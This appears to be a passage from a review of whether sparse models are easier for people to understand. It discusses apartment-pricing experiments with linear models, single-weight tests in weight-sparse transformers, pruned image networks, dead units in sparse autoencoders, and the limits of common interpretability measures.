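Losing even a little accuracy isn't worthwhile if people understand the sparse model no better than the dense one. Rudin argues for short models partly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. The most direct way to test this argument is to give people models of different sizes and see what they can do with them.

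### Apartment prices from two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Each participant estimated the selling prices of apartments, most of them with a model's help. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. Some worked with a linear model that used only two of these facts:

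price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Other participants worked with a linear model that used all eight features. Some participants in each group could see the coefficients, and the rest saw only the predictions. Both models explained 82% of the variance in prices, and their rounded predictions matched for nearly all the apartments in the experiments. Accuracy was equal by design, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

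For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows average results from the first experiment, as given in the 2021 version of the paper. The last column is for an apartment that the researchers invented to make the model give a bad prediction.

| Model | Error in guessing its prediction | Error in own price estimate | Estimate for the odd apartment |
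|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

Sparsity helped people predict what the model would do. Using two features instead of eight halved their error when the coefficients were visible, but made much less difference when the coefficients were hidden. People who saw eight coefficients did worse than people who saw none.

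But although participants understood the visible two-feature model better, they followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, and their final estimates were about equally wrong with either. The two-feature model's own average error on the ordinary apartments was about $180,000, so participants would have done better to copy its predictions. Having any model still helped, since people without one were off by $331,000 on average.

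The odd apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models add $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced it at about $1.5 million, which the researchers were confident was too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The problem seemed to come mainly from showing the coefficients rather than from limiting the number of features. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had similar results.

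The other two experiments suggest a better display could solve this problem. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, a warning about the unusual combination of rooms also removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself.

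The visible coefficients did help the researchers, who designed the odd apartment by noticing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. Gao and Rajaram's group similarly used their bracket circuit to work out which lists the model would get wrong. A readable model may help much more with looking for its weaknesses in advance than with noticing one mistake while pricing a dozen apartments.

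All the participants were laypeople, and both models were linear, so doctors or engineers might behave differently with a rule list or a neural network. The 2021 version mentions two studies of other models. Lage and colleagues found that a rule-based model's size affects how well people can simulate it. Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists use a standard tool for additive models and found that they trusted it too much and misused it, so expertise doesn't guarantee that people will use a readable model well.

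### Testing one weight at a time

Nobody can simulate a whole language model in their head, so researchers test its parts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim ask whether a short description can identify the text on which a single weight matters. Their test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a body of text twice, once normally and once with the weight set to zero, and find the positions where the predictions change most.
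2. Show these passages to another language model, which writes up to 100 short computer functions. Each function answers yes or no at every position in a text, for example "is this word *import* or *from*?"
3. Restore the weight only where the function answers yes, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. This share is the recovery. Then restore it only where the answer is no, which gives the inverse.
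4. Score the function by whichever is smaller, the recovery or one minus the inverse. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and answers yes at no more than half of all positions.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only at "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, the inverse is 10%, and the function scores 0.9. A function that returned yes at random half the time would score about 0.5.

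With 100 attempts per weight, some functions will fit the first text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each weight's best function again on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
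| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These figures cover only non-zero weights. Among weights whose removal raised the loss by at least about 0.0001, 20–30% passed in the sparse models and 0–3% in the dense ones. The sparse models' advantage grew on new text because the dense models' descriptions mostly fitted quirks of the original sample.

The passing weights can give more detail about a unit than its label does. For example, one unit in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The best functions for these weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

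This is good evidence that extreme weight sparsity makes individual weights easier to describe, but weaker evidence that it makes the whole model easier to understand than a dense one. Single weights are a natural unit of analysis for a sparse model, but a dense model spreads its computation over so many weights that removing one seldom matters. Few of the dense weights reached the high-impact range, and none of those sampled from Pythia did. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept that combinations of weights may be the right units in a dense model.

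They also report no loss for the dense models. Drori's two models share an architecture, and the sparse one has more readable weights, but the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy it lost by being sparse.

The pass rate also depends on the test's setup. Changing the language model that wrote the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had higher pass rates. One weight involved in closing quotations scored −0.98 when the functions could examine only the current token, but 0.83 when they could also look back up to eight tokens, because a quotation mark on its own doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Some weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that these functions cannot express. For weights that pass, the test identifies where they act but doesn't establish what they compute there.

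### Pruned image networks

Milder weight sparsity brought no such gain in an earlier experiment. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether unnecessary weights hide a simpler network that people could understand. They pruned ResNet-50 with the lottery-ticket procedure, removing a fifth of the weights in each round.

Frankle and Bau measured interpretability with network dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with pixels that people have labelled with colours, textures, objects and scenes. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a unit highlights 1,000 pixels, 3,000 pixels show a dog, and 250 belong to both, the score is 250/3,750, or about 0.07. They counted a unit as interpretable if it scored above 0.05 for at least one concept, so this unit would pass even though three-quarters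 of the area it highlights isn't dog.

Across runs from three random starts, the number of interpretable units among 2,048 stayed about the same until 83.2% of the weights had been removed, then declined gradually along with accuracy. Removing most of the weights therefore neither helped nor harmed this measure of interpretability. After 89% of the weights had been removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept.

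The result may differ from OpenAI's because the sparsity was much milder. A unit that keeps 16.8% of its 1,000 inputs still has 168, too many for a person to follow. At OpenAI's sparsest setting, it would have about one. Frankle and Bau also kept the number of units fixed, so pruning provided no extra units for separating overlapping features. And network dissection measures what activates a unit, so it could miss an improvement in how easily people can trace the unit's connections.

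Choosing which weights to remove can create recognisable units. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) describes pruned networks, reset to their original random weights, in which some units already match simple concepts such as colours. This fits the idea that pruning is a form of learning, but simple colour detectors are not enough to make an image classifier understandable.

### Dead units on synthetic images

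*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, 2026) makes the strongest claim against activation sparsity. It argues that forcing a network to use very few units destroys its interpretable features, regardless of the method used.

The experiment used a variational autoencoder, a network like beta-VAE, to compress each image into ten numbers and rebuild it. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units was attached to one of its layers, and the two were trained together while the number of active units was lowered from 500 to 50. The images came from dSprites, which contains simple black-and-white shapes, and Shapes3D, which contains coloured objects in a plain room.

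Roy and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it was active on fewer than one image in 1,000. The ± figures show the spread over three training runs.

| Images | Dead units with TopK | Dead units with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 34.4% ± 0.9 | 41.7% ± 4.4 |
| Shapes3D | 62.7% ± 1.3 | 90.6% ± 0.5 |

With 500 active units, only 1.2% of units were dead on dSprites and 4.8% on Shapes3D. Training for another 100 passes through the data revived almost no units on dSprites and lowered the share of dead units on Shapes3D by about three percentage points. The L1 penalty also produced sparser activations than TopK, so the table doesn't compare the two methods at equal sparsity.

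These rates are high and fairly consistent, but dead units don't in themselves make a model harder to understand. The images vary in only five or six ways, so 8,192 units may be far more than the network needs. The autoencoder rebuilt the images about as well after the units died, which suggests it didn't need them. To show that people understood the model less, the researchers would have to examine the surviving units.

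They did count units that closely tracked one property of the image, but the counts are unreliable. For dSprites with 50 active units, one table in the paper gives 1,188 such units and another gives 328.

Roy and colleagues also report that the mutual information gap, a global measure of interpretability, stayed stable while units died. This measure is high when each property, such as shape, is recorded mainly in one of the autoencoder's ten numbers. Those numbers are in a different part of the network from the dead units, so the two results don't conflict. The measure also varied so much between runs that a large change could have gone unnoticed. For dSprites with the L1 penalty, it was 0.226 ± 0.248, a spread larger than the average.

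The experiment shows that some kinds of sparse training can leave much of a layer unused. But it was small, used artificial images and included no human judgements, so it is weak evidence for a fundamental limit. Dead units were also far rarer in the main Sparse Transformer.

### What each measure captures

Researchers who disagree about whether sparsity helps are often measuring different things.

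| Measure | What earns a good score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | A few parts are enough to do a task | Whether people can follow those parts, or the model uses them |
| Automated description | A short text predicts when a unit is active | How strongly it is active and what effect it has |
| Similarity of activating images | Another network finds the images alike | Whether people would recognise a shared concept |
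| Simulation by people | People can predict the model's output | Whether they notice when the output is wrong |

A unit in Drori's sparse story model shows how these measures can disagree. It is most active on words such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", so its automated description would probably be "detector of speech verbs" and score well.

The unit's connections are much less simple. It has 86 non-zero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six make the unit more active on speech verbs. Others make it less active on verbs of thinking, such as "believed", or on "would" and "could". Seven respond to commas and full stops, which a developer who relied on the label would not expect. A few respond to particular words or phrases. The remaining 66 had effects too small to measure. The unit is easy to describe, but a circuit that explained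 its behaviour in full would be large.

People's judgements of a model also depend on what they are asked. In the first apartment experiment, people rated their confidence 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale for the visible two-feature model than for the hidden eight-feature one. But they followed the two models equally closely, and the difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment. So asking people whether they trust or understand a model is a poor substitute for giving them a task.

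### How a sparse model can mislead

Dead units can make a model look simpler than it is. Suppose 900 of a layer's 1,000 units stop activating on any input. The average number of active units per input (L0) is low because the layer has lost most of its width, but each of the 100 remaining units may respond to several unrelated concepts. A researcher who scores only a sample of clear units would miss this problem. Reporting the share of dead units along with L0 and the scores of all the remaining units would reveal it.

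Even when few units are active, their values can also carry information that their labels leave out. For example, a unit for months could have the value 1 for January, 2 for February and so on up to 12. The label "month" would correctly predict when the unit is active, but later layers could read the exact month from its value. One unit in OpenAI's quotation circuit similarly carries information in its sign. SoLU's hidden features and leakage in concept models show that models can learn to use such differences even when they are small. Researchers can check for this by replacing each active value with the unit's average and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

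A very wide sparse layer may split one concept over many units. For example, it might have no unit for dogs but separate units for 50 breeds. Each breed unit responds to images that look alike, so similarity scores rise, and each is easy to describe. But a developer who wants to know whether the model has detected a dog must check all 50, and switching off the poodle unit leaves the other 49 working. This splitting raises scores on measures that assess units one at a time, even though it makes the model as a whole harder to understand.

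Small circuits can still be hard to understand. OpenAI's researchers needed about a day to work out even their simple bracket circuit, and Drori's search found a circuit for a rule that the model had never learned. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size is therefore a reason to expect easier explanations, but it doesn't measure how long people take to explain a circuit or how often their explanations are correct.

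### Which kinds of sparsity have helped people

The best evidence from studies with people concerns small models of tabular data. Using fewer features made a visible linear model much easier to simulate, and Lage and colleagues found similar results for rule-based models. The two-rule entry in the FICO challenge also did well when data scientists had to predict its output. None of this shows that people make better decisions with a sparse model, and the apartment experiments found no such benefit.

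For neural networks, blinded tests with people give some evidence that SoLU makes models easier to understand, but SoLU only approximates sparsity and hides some features. The evidence for strict activation sparsity is mostly automated descriptions, as in the Sparse Transformer, and the designers' own interpretations of a few units. Sparse CLIP's main evidence is its Clarity score.

Extreme weight sparsity has stronger support because there are several kinds of evidence for it. The circuits are smaller, the weights are easier to describe, and researchers correctly predicted when a model would fail. But those researchers had built the model and chosen a simple circuit. A more convincing test would give outside engineers a sparse model and a dense one with equal loss, along with the best post-hoc tools for the dense one. The engineers would have a fixed time to predict which new inputs each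 model gets wrong.
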